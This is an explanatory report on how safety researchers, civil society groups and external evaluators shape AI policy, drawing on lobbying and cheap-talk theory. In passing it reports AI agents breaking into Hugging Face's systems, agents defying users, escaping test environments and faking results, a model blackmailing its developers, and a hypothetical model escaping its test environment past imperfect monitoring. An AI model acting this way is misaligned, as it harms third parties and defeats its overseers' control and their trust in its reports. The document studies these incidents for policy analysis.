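# How safety researchers, civil society groups and external auditors influence AI policy

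## Who tries to influence AI policy, and how influence can be recognised

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The small number of companies that train these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called developers. AI policy here means what officials require of developers, and officials are all those who make or apply public policy, including legislators and their staff, ministers, governors and regulators.

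Much AI policy is still undecided. The European Union and California have passed binding laws, but in early December 2026 the US federal government was relying on a voluntary accord that six company heads had signed with President Trump in September. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will have a new chance to write binding rules when they take control of Congress in 2027, though Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back.

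Companies lobby on AI policy. Civil society groups, safety researchers and external evaluators also try to shape it, from outside both government and company management.

### The actors and their money

A civil society group is a non-profit organisation that tries to influence policy and is not a company, a trade association or part of government. Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute focus on AI. Public Citizen and Consumer Reports are older consumer organisations that took up AI later. All four signed a letter to the US Senate on 16 September 2026, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further than federal law.

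Groups of this kind also write policy briefs. Toh (2026) wrote *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and it appeared the day before a Senate hearing on the same subject. This category also includes think tanks such as AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits of developers but does not conduct any. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, out of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The donors included the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, an insurer that writes standards auditors would check, and current and former employees of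 frontier developers.

Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of them work for developers, which pay their salaries and control what they may disclose. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but that OpenAI disputes this and cites its rules on sensitive information.

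Other researchers have left AI developers or never worked for one. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. He resigned, partly so that he could speak more freely, and now runs a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project. He mainly offers officials forecasts. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed at a 50% chance that AI systems will do the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. Redwood Research, another non-profit, runs technical studies of how humans might lose control of AI systems. Donors pay for most outside research, and a single donor can matter a great deal. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker behind AVERI, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone to Epoch AI, a research body that tracks trends in AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

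An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its AI systems or examines its safety practices. Three that come up repeatedly are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer and whether they might act against human intentions. It has also investigated incidents and, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, produced a pilot report on the risks of AI agents inside those companies.

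METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with some support from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and, unlike AVERI, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies and depends on them for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, but counts credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the provider can withdraw them.

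These categories overlap. On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee heard from Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research. The hearing concerned an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) presents METR's role as supplying reliable facts about what AI systems have done. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter also urged government and companies to disclose more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes four steps on behalf of Apollo Research.

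METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access to the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR would be an obvious candidate for that work, so it has a stake in whether officials accept the recommendation. The recommendation may well be right even so, and METR had already documented 44 cases of agents that defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results.

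### Evaluation, audit and advocacy

Since one organisation can do several of these things, it helps to sort the documents instead of the organisations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definitions. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines whether a company's claims are accurate or whether it meets a stated standard, and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. An advocacy report argues that officials should take a particular action.

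In a hypothetical case, testers find that a model escapes from its sealed test environment in 40 of 100 runs. This finding is an evaluation. The developer has claimed that its monitoring catches 95% of escapes, but an outside team checks the internal logs and finds that it catches 80%. This is an audit, because the team checked a claim and reached a verdict on it. A third document cites both numbers and recommends that Congress make monitoring compulsory. Laboratory tests cannot settle whether Congress should do so, because that also depends on what monitoring costs and how much risk the public should bear.

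Evaluations, audits and advocacy reports can fail in different ways. An evaluation can be accurate but reveal little about what happens outside the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research points out in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An audit can be careful but have little value because the standard it uses is weak. An advocacy report can get every fact right and still recommend a bad law.

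By this strict vocabulary there were hardly any audits of frontier developers before 2026. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators in December 2025 had only the access of an ordinary user, and that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. The nearest thing they could point to was a few early reviews, such as METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, which they place at the lowest of four levels of assurance. (Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among their co-authors, so some prospective auditors helped to write the case for audits.)

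Politicians use terms such as "independent audit" more loosely. After METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident, a US senator used that term for their work in a letter to OpenAI (Capitol Releases). The same investigation was then used in advocacy. Fortune (2026) cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, as saying that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation as OpenAI had limited this one. The article also calls for a regulator with the power to compel evidence.

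Many people in the field dislike calling their own work advocacy. BlueDot, a training organisation that interviewed about 30 people in AI safety, mostly in Britain, defines advocacy as any activity aimed at influencing decisions in political, economic and social institutions, including policy recommendations. By that definition, METR's proposals are advocacy, but its measurements alone mostly are not.

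### Where in the process influence can happen

A policy passes through stages, and a group that is powerless at one may be strong at another.

An issue first has to reach the agenda. In June 2025, a US House committee concerned with Chinese competition held a hearing on AI. One member, Neal Dunn, raised a recent experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed its developers. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes the exchange. It led to no legislation, but the committee spent part of the hearing on whether anyone could control such systems.

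The next stage is drafting, when drafters decide who must report what, to whom and by when. The civil society letter of September 2026 was meant to influence this stage, since the Senate was still working on a framework. At the adoption stage, officials vote, sign or veto. A group can succeed at this stage by keeping a measure from becoming law. In June 2025, for example, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and opponents wanted that provision dropped.

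Implementation is the next stage, and it receives the least attention. A regulator with a new law needs methods, staff and definitions, and may lack all of them. At this stage, METR is under contract to help the European AI Office work out how to assess the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. California has also begun implementation work by writing standards for auditors.

A researcher who studies only one stage of policymaking can miss influence at an earlier one. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who sees hardly any lobbying as a European law passes and concludes that interest groups had no effect. The groups may have shaped the text before it became public, and then had no reason to lobby.

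### Why agreement is not influence

Political scientists usually define a group as having influence when it wanted an outcome and the outcome came about at least partly because the group wanted it. This causal link is harder to show than what the group wanted.

If Congress makes audits of frontier developers mandatory in 2027, the signatories of the September letter will have got what they asked for, but their letter may not have been the cause. Roughly three out of four Californians said in spring 2026 that government should require tests of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The July incident would also have pushed Congress towards mandatory audits, even without the letter. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, warn that a group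 looks more influential than it is when public opinion backs its position. It is just as easy to underestimate a group's influence, because a group that fails to improve a bill may have stopped an opponent from making it much worse.

Researchers have three usual methods, and Dür goes through the defects of each.

The simplest compares wishes with outcomes. In one version, the researcher takes the distance between the group's ideal and the starting position, and subtracts the distance between the group's ideal and the final decision:

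influence score = |ideal − start| − |ideal − final|

Suppose a bill gives developers 30 days to report a serious incident, a group asks for 3 days, and the final law sets 10. The gap between the group's request and the text has shrunk from 27 days to 7, so the group scores 20. This method can be applied to many cases at once, and because it measures only results, it captures the effects of even secret lobbying. However, it does not show who caused those results. If the committee chair had settled on 10 days before the group wrote to her, the score would still be 20. If a trade association had pressed for 60 days and the group had kept the limit at 30, the score would be zero despite the group's influence. Stated wishes are also unreliable, since a group that would be happy with 10 days has good reason to ask for 3.

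A second method is to ask the participants, or well-placed observers, who had influence. This takes little effort and can in principle cover every channel of influence, but it measures reputation. Suppose a researcher asks ten legislative aides who shaped the reporting deadline, and eight name the group whose director had been on television. None of them mentions the law professor who sent in the wording, because the aide who dealt with her has since left. Participants also have reasons to misstate their influence. Groups that depend on donors need to show results. METR's *Why donate?* presents its research as central to forecasts of AI's effects, which may be true, but a fundraising page has a reason to say so either way. Others play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business has all the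 influence, and business lobbyists complain about the non-governmental organisations.

Process tracing, the third method, reconstructs a single decision step by step and tests rival explanations against the order of events and the documents. For the reporting deadline, the researcher might find a memo from the group dated 3 March that proposes 10 days, and a committee draft dated 9 March that uses the same phrase. That is much better evidence than a score, but it can still mislead, because the phrase in both texts may come from an older state law. And if the group made its suggestion by telephone, a strict researcher will mistake the lack of a record for a lack of influence. The method also has no standard for judging how much influence a group had. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that fended off a European compensation fund for oil spills. The study judged the forum not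 particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür reasonably disagrees, since the forum got what it wanted.

He says that process tracing tends to understate influence and that comparing what groups wanted with what they got tends to overstate it, so he recommends using both methods. He admits that this doesn't tell a researcher what to conclude when the two disagree. For AI laws, I would put the most weight on dated drafts and amendments, where they exist, and the least on what participants later say about themselves.

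### The central question

Unlike most lobbyists, safety researchers and evaluators understand AI systems, and a few of them have seen inside the companies. Their influence may come from this knowledge. To test that, the question is whether they gave officials exclusive information, meaning information relevant to a decision that officials could not have obtained from any other source in time. Much technical information is not exclusive, because anyone who looks can find it. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan had the US Government Accountability Office test four popular chatbots, and that it obtained material useful for planning terrorist attacks without her needing an outside evaluator.

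According to Dür and De Bièvre, groups can trade expertise for influence when officials depend on it, but exclusivity matters because officials can play groups off against one another if they all hold the same resources. Formal models of lobbying define more precisely when groups can make this trade. There are several alternatives to this informational explanation of influence, and each would leave different evidence.

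| Possible basis of influence | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Exclusive information | Officials change a provision after learning something that only an evaluator or researcher could tell them, and the change fits what they learned |
| Public alarm | Rules follow incidents and opinion polls, whatever the evaluators had reported |
| Trusted networks | Officials keep turning to the same circle of experts, even when the advice contains nothing new |
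| Money | Officials' positions follow donations and election spending |
| Drafting help | Officials who already agreed achieve more, and nobody changes their mind |
| Companies' own interests | Rules pass where large developers accept them or already comply |

Dür reports on a large American project that followed 98 policy issues and found that a group's finances only weakly predicted its success. It is unclear whether this holds for AI, where companies are very rich and specialists are very few.

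Several of these answers can be true of one decision, and the Hugging Face incident shows how hard they are to separate. METR and Redwood Research learned things about the agents' behaviour that senators could not have found out alone, and the same findings made alarming news. At the September hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should be liable for faulty products like any other manufacturer, a position he could have taken without an evaluator's help. Several of his colleagues backed Painter's narrower request for public reporting of incidents. Their support looks more like the effect of expert advice, though a senator who was merely alarmed might have found the request just as attractive.

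## When information gives a group influence

When an expert tells an official that an AI system is dangerous, the official usually cannot check the claim herself, and she knows that the expert wants a particular law. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have tried to work out when such advice should change her mind. They use the term informational lobbying for attempts to influence officials by giving them information that changes their beliefs about a policy's effects.

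### Advice that officials cannot check

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The sender loses nothing by talking and the receiver cannot verify the report, so economists call it cheap talk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) covers the two extreme cases. The sender can reveal everything if both sides want exactly the same thing, but can convey nothing useful if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most advice to officials falls between these extremes.

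Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) set out a simple version with a chief executive and a regional manager who always wants a bit more than the executive does. It fits an evaluator and an official just as well. Suppose the evaluator has tested an AI system and knows how risky it is on a scale from 0 to 1. The official knows only that every value is equally likely. She has to choose how strict a rule to make, on the same scale, and wants the strictness to match the risk. The evaluator wants a rule that is stricter than that by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its own ideal:

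official's loss = (rule − risk)²

evaluator's loss = (rule − risk − b)²

The official cannot rely on exact figures from the evaluator. If b is 0.1 and the official believed every figure, an evaluator that found a risk of 0.4 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. The official would expect this and subtract 0.1, the evaluator would add more to compensate, and eventually the official could learn nothing from the figures. But the official can still believe a coarser report that places the risk in one of a few ranges. Jiang (2024), in *Cheap Talk and Bayesian Persuasion Models*, explains why there are only a few. In equilibrium, a stable pattern in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, any two rules the official might adopt must lie at least some minimum distance apart.

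To find the ranges, call their boundaries a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. An official who learns that the risk lies between two boundaries does best to choose the midpoint. Now take an evaluator whose finding falls exactly on the boundary aᵢ. It must be indifferent between the report for the range below and the report for the range above, because otherwise an evaluator with a finding slightly to one side would misreport. Its ideal rule, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

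aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

So each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length w, the N ranges have lengths w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on, and together they must fill the whole scale:

Nw + 2N(N−1)b = 1

Since w has to be positive, N distinguishable messages are possible only if

2N(N−1)b < 1

The same lengths determine the official's expected loss. The risk falls in a range of length L with probability L, and the average squared error within that range is L²/12, so each range adds L³/12 to the expected loss.

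| Evaluator's bias b | Messages possible | Boundaries between them | Official's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 |

With b at 0.1, the evaluator can report whether the risk is below or above 0.3, and the official responds with a rule of 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. The cutoff is 0.3 because an evaluator that finds exactly that risk would like a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both. The official's expected loss falls to 0.031, from 0.083 without any report. Two messages are possible only if 2 × 2 × 1 × b is less than 1. With b at 0.25 it equals 1, so the evaluator can send only one message, whatever it finds, and the official learns nothing.

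The ranges are uneven. A group that leans towards strict rules can report good news precisely but bad news only vaguely, because officials expect it to exaggerate danger. Officials learn little from the reassurances of a developer that wants lax rules, but it can be precise and credible when it admits danger.

Cheap talk also cannot make rules stricter on average. In the example with two messages, the official chooses 0.15 in 30% of cases and 0.65 in 70%, which averages 0.5, the same as she would have chosen with no report. The evaluator's expected loss still falls, from 0.093 to 0.041, because the rules fit the risk better. If a group's reports only ever lead officials to tighten rules, either the officials were too complacent to begin with or the group's influence comes from something other than this kind of information.

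The formula gives only the maximum number of messages that can work. As presented in lecture slides from Columbia University, the theorem says that if N messages can work, so can any smaller number, including one, so officials may ignore an adviser they could have believed. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.) The maximum also applies only to a single report. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that a long back-and-forth conversation can do better when b lies between 1/8 and about 0.35, so an evaluator with a bias of 0.25 may still be able to inform officials if they keep talking to it.

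In the original model, the sender also gets its knowledge for free, while real evaluators have to pay for theirs. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender who chooses what to find out and pays for it, and concludes that such a sender passes on everything it has learned. The intuition is that nobody would pay to learn a distinction they would then leave out of their report. On this view, an official who worries about an evaluator's bias should look less at how it words its reports and more at which tests it chose to run.

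### Evidence that officials can check

A log or transcript from a test differs from bare advice because an official with the right help can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. In their models, people with information can withhold it but cannot lie about it.

Suppose a developer tests a system and gets a risk score of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, each equally likely. The developer wants the official to think the risk is low, and can either publish the score or stay silent.

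If the official assumed that a silent developer had the average score of 0.5, developers with scores of 0.1 and 0.3 would publish to show that theirs were better. The remaining scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 average 0.7, so the developer with 0.5 would publish too. That would raise the average to 0.8, and the developer with 0.7 would also publish. Only the developer with the worst score would have no reason to publish, so the official could infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

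It is an appealing result, since it suggests that officials need no power to compel disclosure. But the official has to know that a score exists. Dye (1985) analysed what happens when she does not. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer never ran the test. Silence may then be innocent, and the unravelling stops partway. Developers with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 publish, while those with 0.7 and 0.9 stay silent among the developers that have nothing to publish. The official's best estimate for a silent developer is now about 0.59:

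(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.7 ≈ 0.59

The official therefore treats a developer with a score of 0.9 as only slightly riskier than average. This hurts developers that ran no test, because the official would otherwise have put them at 0.5.

This seems closer to the position of officials who deal with AI companies, since outsiders often do not know which internal tests a company has run. An evaluator can be useful by establishing that a test took place, even without revealing any scores. A law requiring developers to list their tests would serve the same purpose, while contract terms that let a developer withhold an evaluator's results would undermine it.

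### Spending and rival advisers

Even a group with no checkable evidence can sometimes inform an official by spending money. Potters and van Winden (1992) treated lobbying as a costly signal. Suppose a new rule would be worth $100,000 to a civil society group if a risk is real, but only $30,000 if it is not. If a campaign costs $50,000, the group will run it only when the risk is real, so the official can infer that the risk is real from the spending alone. If the campaign costs $20,000, the group will run it either way, and the official learns nothing. She also learns nothing if the rule is worth the same to the group in both cases.

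So the sacrifice has to be large for the particular sender. When a developer with billions spends a few million dollars, an official learns little about its beliefs, but the same sum would be a serious sacrifice for most non-profits. A resignation can work the same way. By leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo gave officials a reason to think that he meant what he said, though his leaving was weaker evidence that he was right.

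Groups often combine talk and spending. *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) includes both in a model of how companies inform the US Congress about tariffs.

Officials can also consult advisers with opposing interests. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) draws on theoretical work by Krishna and Morgan, in which an official hears from two informed lobbyists who want opposite decisions. Each lobbyist's message limits how much the other can exaggerate, and under some conditions the official learns the whole truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1986) concluded that when evidence can be checked, even an official who does not think hard about what an adviser's silence means can decide well if somebody always has an interest in revealing what the others hide.

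There are exceptions. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that extra advisers can leave a decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence has a downside for them, because each may disclose less when there is another.

A more basic difficulty in AI policy is that both advisers have to know the facts. A civil society group that has never had inside access to a developer can object to the developer's claims but rarely correct them. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, cites work with Li in which AI companies know more than officials about possible harms. Officials struggle to get this information from the companies, which hope to profit from AI, and the problem gets worse as market competition increases. Competition between developers therefore can't replace a well-informed critic. An external evaluator with access could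 be that critic, provided its interests differ from the developer's.

### What a report is worth to an official

These models suggest a simple measure of what a report is worth:

value of a report = expected loss without it − expected loss with it

For the evaluator with a bias of 0.1, the value is 0.083 − 0.031, or about 0.052.

Now suppose a government institute that the official trusts has already told her whether the risk is above or below 0.3. Her loss is then 0.031 with or without the evaluator's report, so the report's value is zero. The evaluator may have done excellent work, perhaps more careful than the institute's, but the official would have made the same decision without it.

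Partial overlap also makes the evaluator's report much less useful. Suppose instead that the institute can tell only whether the risk is above or below 0.5. Its report alone lowers the official's loss to 0.021. If the evaluator knows what the institute has reported, it can still indicate whether the risk is in the lower or upper part of that half of the scale, but its bias is now large compared with the remaining range, so the official's loss falls only to 0.015. The evaluator's report reduces the loss by about 0.006, roughly a ninth of the reduction it produced when nobody else had tested anything.

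A report also has no value to an official who would make the same choice whatever it contained, for instance because her party has already decided how to vote. The measure covers the benefit to the official, not to the group, and she may use an accurate report to adopt a rule the group dislikes.

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, doubt that lobbyists' information is often worth much by this standard. US legislators already hear from committees, party whips, colleagues, the White House and their own voters. When they vote, they need only enough information to choose between two options, yet lobbyists send them long reports and detailed analyses. If legislators could manage without most of this, they must want it for another reason.

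### Trading information for access

One explanation is that officials need a steady supply of information to do their jobs, and give groups access to policymaking in exchange, for example by inviting them to a consultation or showing them an early draft. Bouwen (2002) made this argument about companies that lobby the European Union, and Tallberg et al. later extended it to non-governmental organisations that lobby international organisations.

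The information a group trades for access does not have to be exclusive or change an official's mind. An official with two assistants may well prefer a reliable ten-page summary of public facts to a week of reading. But access only gives the group an opportunity to influence policy. A group can attend every meeting without changing the policy, so a list of meetings is weak evidence of influence.

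Hall and Deardorff discuss another kind of exchange, in which groups give campaign money in return for votes. No court will enforce such a deal, and the sums are strangely small. In one of the more careful studies they cite, farm groups appeared to win votes on the 1985 farm bill for an extra $180 each. This kind of exchange also doesn't explain why legislators meet think tanks and public interest groups that have no money to give and no large membership to mobilise.

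### Lobbying as free labour

Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbying mostly works as a legislative subsidy. A group gives free research, drafting and strategic help to legislators who already agree with it, so that they can do more to pursue their existing goals. Legislators need this help because they care about many issues and have too little time for them, while a lobbyist specialises in a few. In this theory, lobbying adds to a legislator's resources without changing her preferences.

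How much a group gains depends on how it gives the help. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours of staff time and spends 20 of them on AI. A group gives the office AI research that would have taken its staff ten hours. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours, and if it still spends a fifth of its time on AI, AI gets 22 hours. The office moves eight hours of its own staff time to other issues, so the group's ten hours of work add only two hours to AI. If the office spent 60% of its time on AI, the same help would add six hours. Groups therefore have good reason to help their strongest allies most.

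Help works better when it requires the office's own effort. If the group offers an hour of work for every hour the office puts in, the same 20 staff hours produce 40 hours of work on AI. The office may even move staff from other issues to get more matching help. Hall and Deardorff think this is closer to real lobbying, since an outsider with a good amendment still needs someone in the office to negotiate over it and introduce it.

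This theory predicts that groups will mainly lobby allies, especially powerful ones such as committee leaders, and will rarely lobby undecided legislators. It also predicts that groups with no money for elections will still get access if their research is useful. Other researchers had already found that groups concentrate on their allies. That finding was hard to reconcile with the main existing model of lobbying as persuasion, by Austen-Smith and Wright, which predicts that groups will lobby undecided legislators the most.

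I would not treat the lobbying of allies as proof of the subsidy theory. In Sobel and Crawford's model, an official also learns most from advisers who want nearly the same thing as she does, because more messages are possible when b, the gap between their preferences, is small. Both theories can explain a long meeting between a safety group and a sympathetic senator. They differ over whether the meeting changed the senator's view of what the law should require or provided better material for a view the senator already held.

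Hall and Deardorff accept that groups sometimes try to change legislators' minds. They expect this when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt, but they think these conditions seldom occur together. Weak preferences may be more common in AI policy than in farm policy, because the subject is new and many legislators have had little reason to take a firm position.

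Hall and Miler extend the theory beyond the writing of laws to legislators who challenge the decisions of government agencies. Such challenges take time and effort, and lobbyists can make them easier for legislators who already want to intervene.

Accepting free help from like-minded groups is not corrupt, but it has a downside for the public because legislators will work harder on the issues of the groups that can afford to help them. Hall and Deardorff note that business dominates federal lobbying, so public interest groups can offer the same kind of help but do not compete on equal terms.

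### Whether lobbyists earn more for knowledge or connections

Lobbyists' fees offer some evidence of what clients think matters. Bertrand and colleagues collected US federal lobbying records for about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to any politician whose campaign the lobbyist had donated to, and as a specialist if at least a quarter of the lobbyist's work, by value, was on the same issue in every active year.

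Measuring lobbyists' connections by their donations misses many close ties. Among 127 lobbyists with a relative in Congress, only 38.6% had donated to that relative.

Bertrand and colleagues found that when a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician were more likely to take up the same new issues. The overlap in new issues was 17% to 77% higher than average, depending on what the study controlled for. If lobbyists were paid only for their expertise, one who specialised in health care would have little reason to switch to defence because a politician they knew had done so.

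Politicians also showed some sign of wanting expertise. About 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician came from the opposing party, but the share was about 9 percentage points higher among specialists. This fits the theory that officials learn more from informed people with opposite leanings, and a simple exchange of favours would not explain it. But specialists from the opposing party made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists on average, compared with 59.1% for non-specialists from the politician's own party.

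Lobbyists with connections also earned more than specialists. For lobbying firms that worked for outside clients, a report was worth 3–5% more if the team included a specialist in one of its issues, and 8–10% more if the team included someone connected to a politician who worked on one of them. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated what individual lobbyists added, specialists earned no premium, and lobbyists with at least five connections earned roughly 6–10% more.

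These are prices, which reflect scarcity as much as usefulness. Knowledge may matter a great deal and still be cheap because many people have it. Bertrand and colleagues point out that lobbyists need not be experts themselves, since a firm can bring in experts from industry or universities. They also found that when spending on an issue surged, the lobbyists who newly took it up were mostly non-specialists, and specialists in the issue did not earn more. Frontier AI could be different if only a few people understand how the systems behave or have seen the evidence.

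Connections may also make information more credible. Bertrand and colleagues quote the Republican congressman John Boehner, who wrote in 2006 that members of Congress needed long-standing relationships to tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones. In the terms of the cheap-talk model, a long relationship helps an official judge the size of b. A safety researcher with new information may still need a trusted intermediary before anyone acts on it.

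### Predictions for AI policy, and a test

If cheap talk explains outsiders' influence on AI policy, we would expect officials to respond most to advisers whose aims are close to their own, to take a developer's admission of danger more seriously than its reassurances, and to sometimes relax a rule because of reports from safety groups. If checkable evidence matters more, outsiders' influence should depend on whether officials know which tests exist, and evaluators should gain influence when they get access to records. The theory of costly signals predicts that officials will pay attention to campaigns and resignations that hurt the people behind them.

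If groups trade information for access, a reliable summary of public facts should be enough to get a group into a consultation. If they mainly subsidise their allies, legislators who already wanted a law should sponsor bills containing language that outside groups drafted. Hillier expects this in the United States in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, with some bills close to the positions of Americans for Responsible Innovation and others close to those of Build American AI, a pro-industry group. If connections matter most, former staff and old colleagues should get further than strangers with better evidence.

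Callander also predicts that evidence that could have changed a law when a technology was new may have no effect once the industry is strong enough to block the change. Officials learn about a new technology mainly by watching people use it, but the industry gains political power as use spreads.

Many of these mechanisms can operate at once, so a claim that exclusive information changed a particular decision needs a stricter test. It has four parts:

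1. The information was new. Officials did not already have it in a briefing, a news story or an earlier report.
2. No one else could have supplied it in time. This is hard to establish, because it concerns what other people could have done. The best evidence is usually about access, such as records that only one outside team was able to see.
3. Officials believed it. They may have had it checked, or relied on it when they had something to lose by being wrong.
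4. The decision changed because of it. A draft from before the report should differ from one written afterwards, in a way that fits the finding, and there should be no better explanation for the change.

In the earlier hypothetical audit, an outside team used internal logs to disprove a developer's claim about its monitoring. If no other outsider had access to the logs, the finding probably passes the first two parts of the test. If a committee then accepts the finding and adds a duty to have monitoring claims checked independently, it may pass all four. But if the committee's draft already contained that duty, the finding fails the fourth part, even if senators quote it in the debate. The team may still have helped the sponsors defend the bill, which would be a legislative subsidy.

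## AI safety researchers as an expert community

Few findings are likely to pass all four parts of that test, yet officials still consult safety researchers, perhaps because they do not yet know what kind of problem AI is and want a recognised group of experts to explain it. Haas (1992) called such a group an epistemic community in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy.

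### What makes experts an epistemic community

Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. The members can come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

1. values that give them a reason to act
2. beliefs about what causes the problems in their field, and so about which policies would help
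3. standards for deciding whether a claim is true
4. a common policy project to which they apply their expertise

A safety researcher might want above all to prevent a catastrophe, believe that training can produce AI systems that deceive their testers, accept certain experiments as evidence of this, and work to make testing mandatory. An engineer who interprets the same experiments the same way but has no policy aim belongs to the profession but not to the expert community.

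Interest groups also have values and policy aims, but according to Haas, experts, unlike interest groups, would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about cause and effect. He mentions atmospheric scientists who kept to their scientific beliefs about the ozone layer even though these went against their employer's immediate economic needs. This precedent is relevant to AI because many safety researchers work for developers.

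Such a community can influence policy when officials are uncertain. In the cheap-talk model, the official knows what she wants and lacks only one fact, the size of the risk. The officials Haas describes may not know what they want. They can't tell which policy would serve their interests or who their allies will be, and their usual procedures may not fit the problem. Often they admit this and ask for help only after a crisis. Experts can then explain the likely effects of each option, how one issue affects another, and who stands to gain or lose.

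*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) recounts a case from the same journal issue. Governments did not originally think of services as something trade agreements should cover, and they saw opening these markets as risky. A network of specialists persuaded them that opening them would benefit the public, and services became part of the world trade talks. Once governments had accepted the idea, the specialists' influence faded.

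Some officials have less respectable reasons for consulting experts. Haas notes that they may want experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to share the blame if it goes wrong. He thinks experts consulted for these reasons can still end up steering the policy.

Members of the community need to take posts in ministries, regulators and advisory bodies to keep their influence. They can then apply their view of the problem to every later decision, including routine ones that no outsider would hear about. But Haas cites studies of American policy in which scientists had only slight and temporary effects, and says that politics tends to decide an issue when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions.

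### Cross's five conditions in 2026

Cross expects more cohesive expert communities to have more influence. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) took from her work five conditions that make such a community persuasive, and concluded that the AI community broadly met all five. He defined that community very widely, including engineers, academics and campaigners. He also belonged to it himself, as a researcher at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. Safety researchers in 2026 are a narrower group in a more crowded debate, so his conclusions need reassessing.

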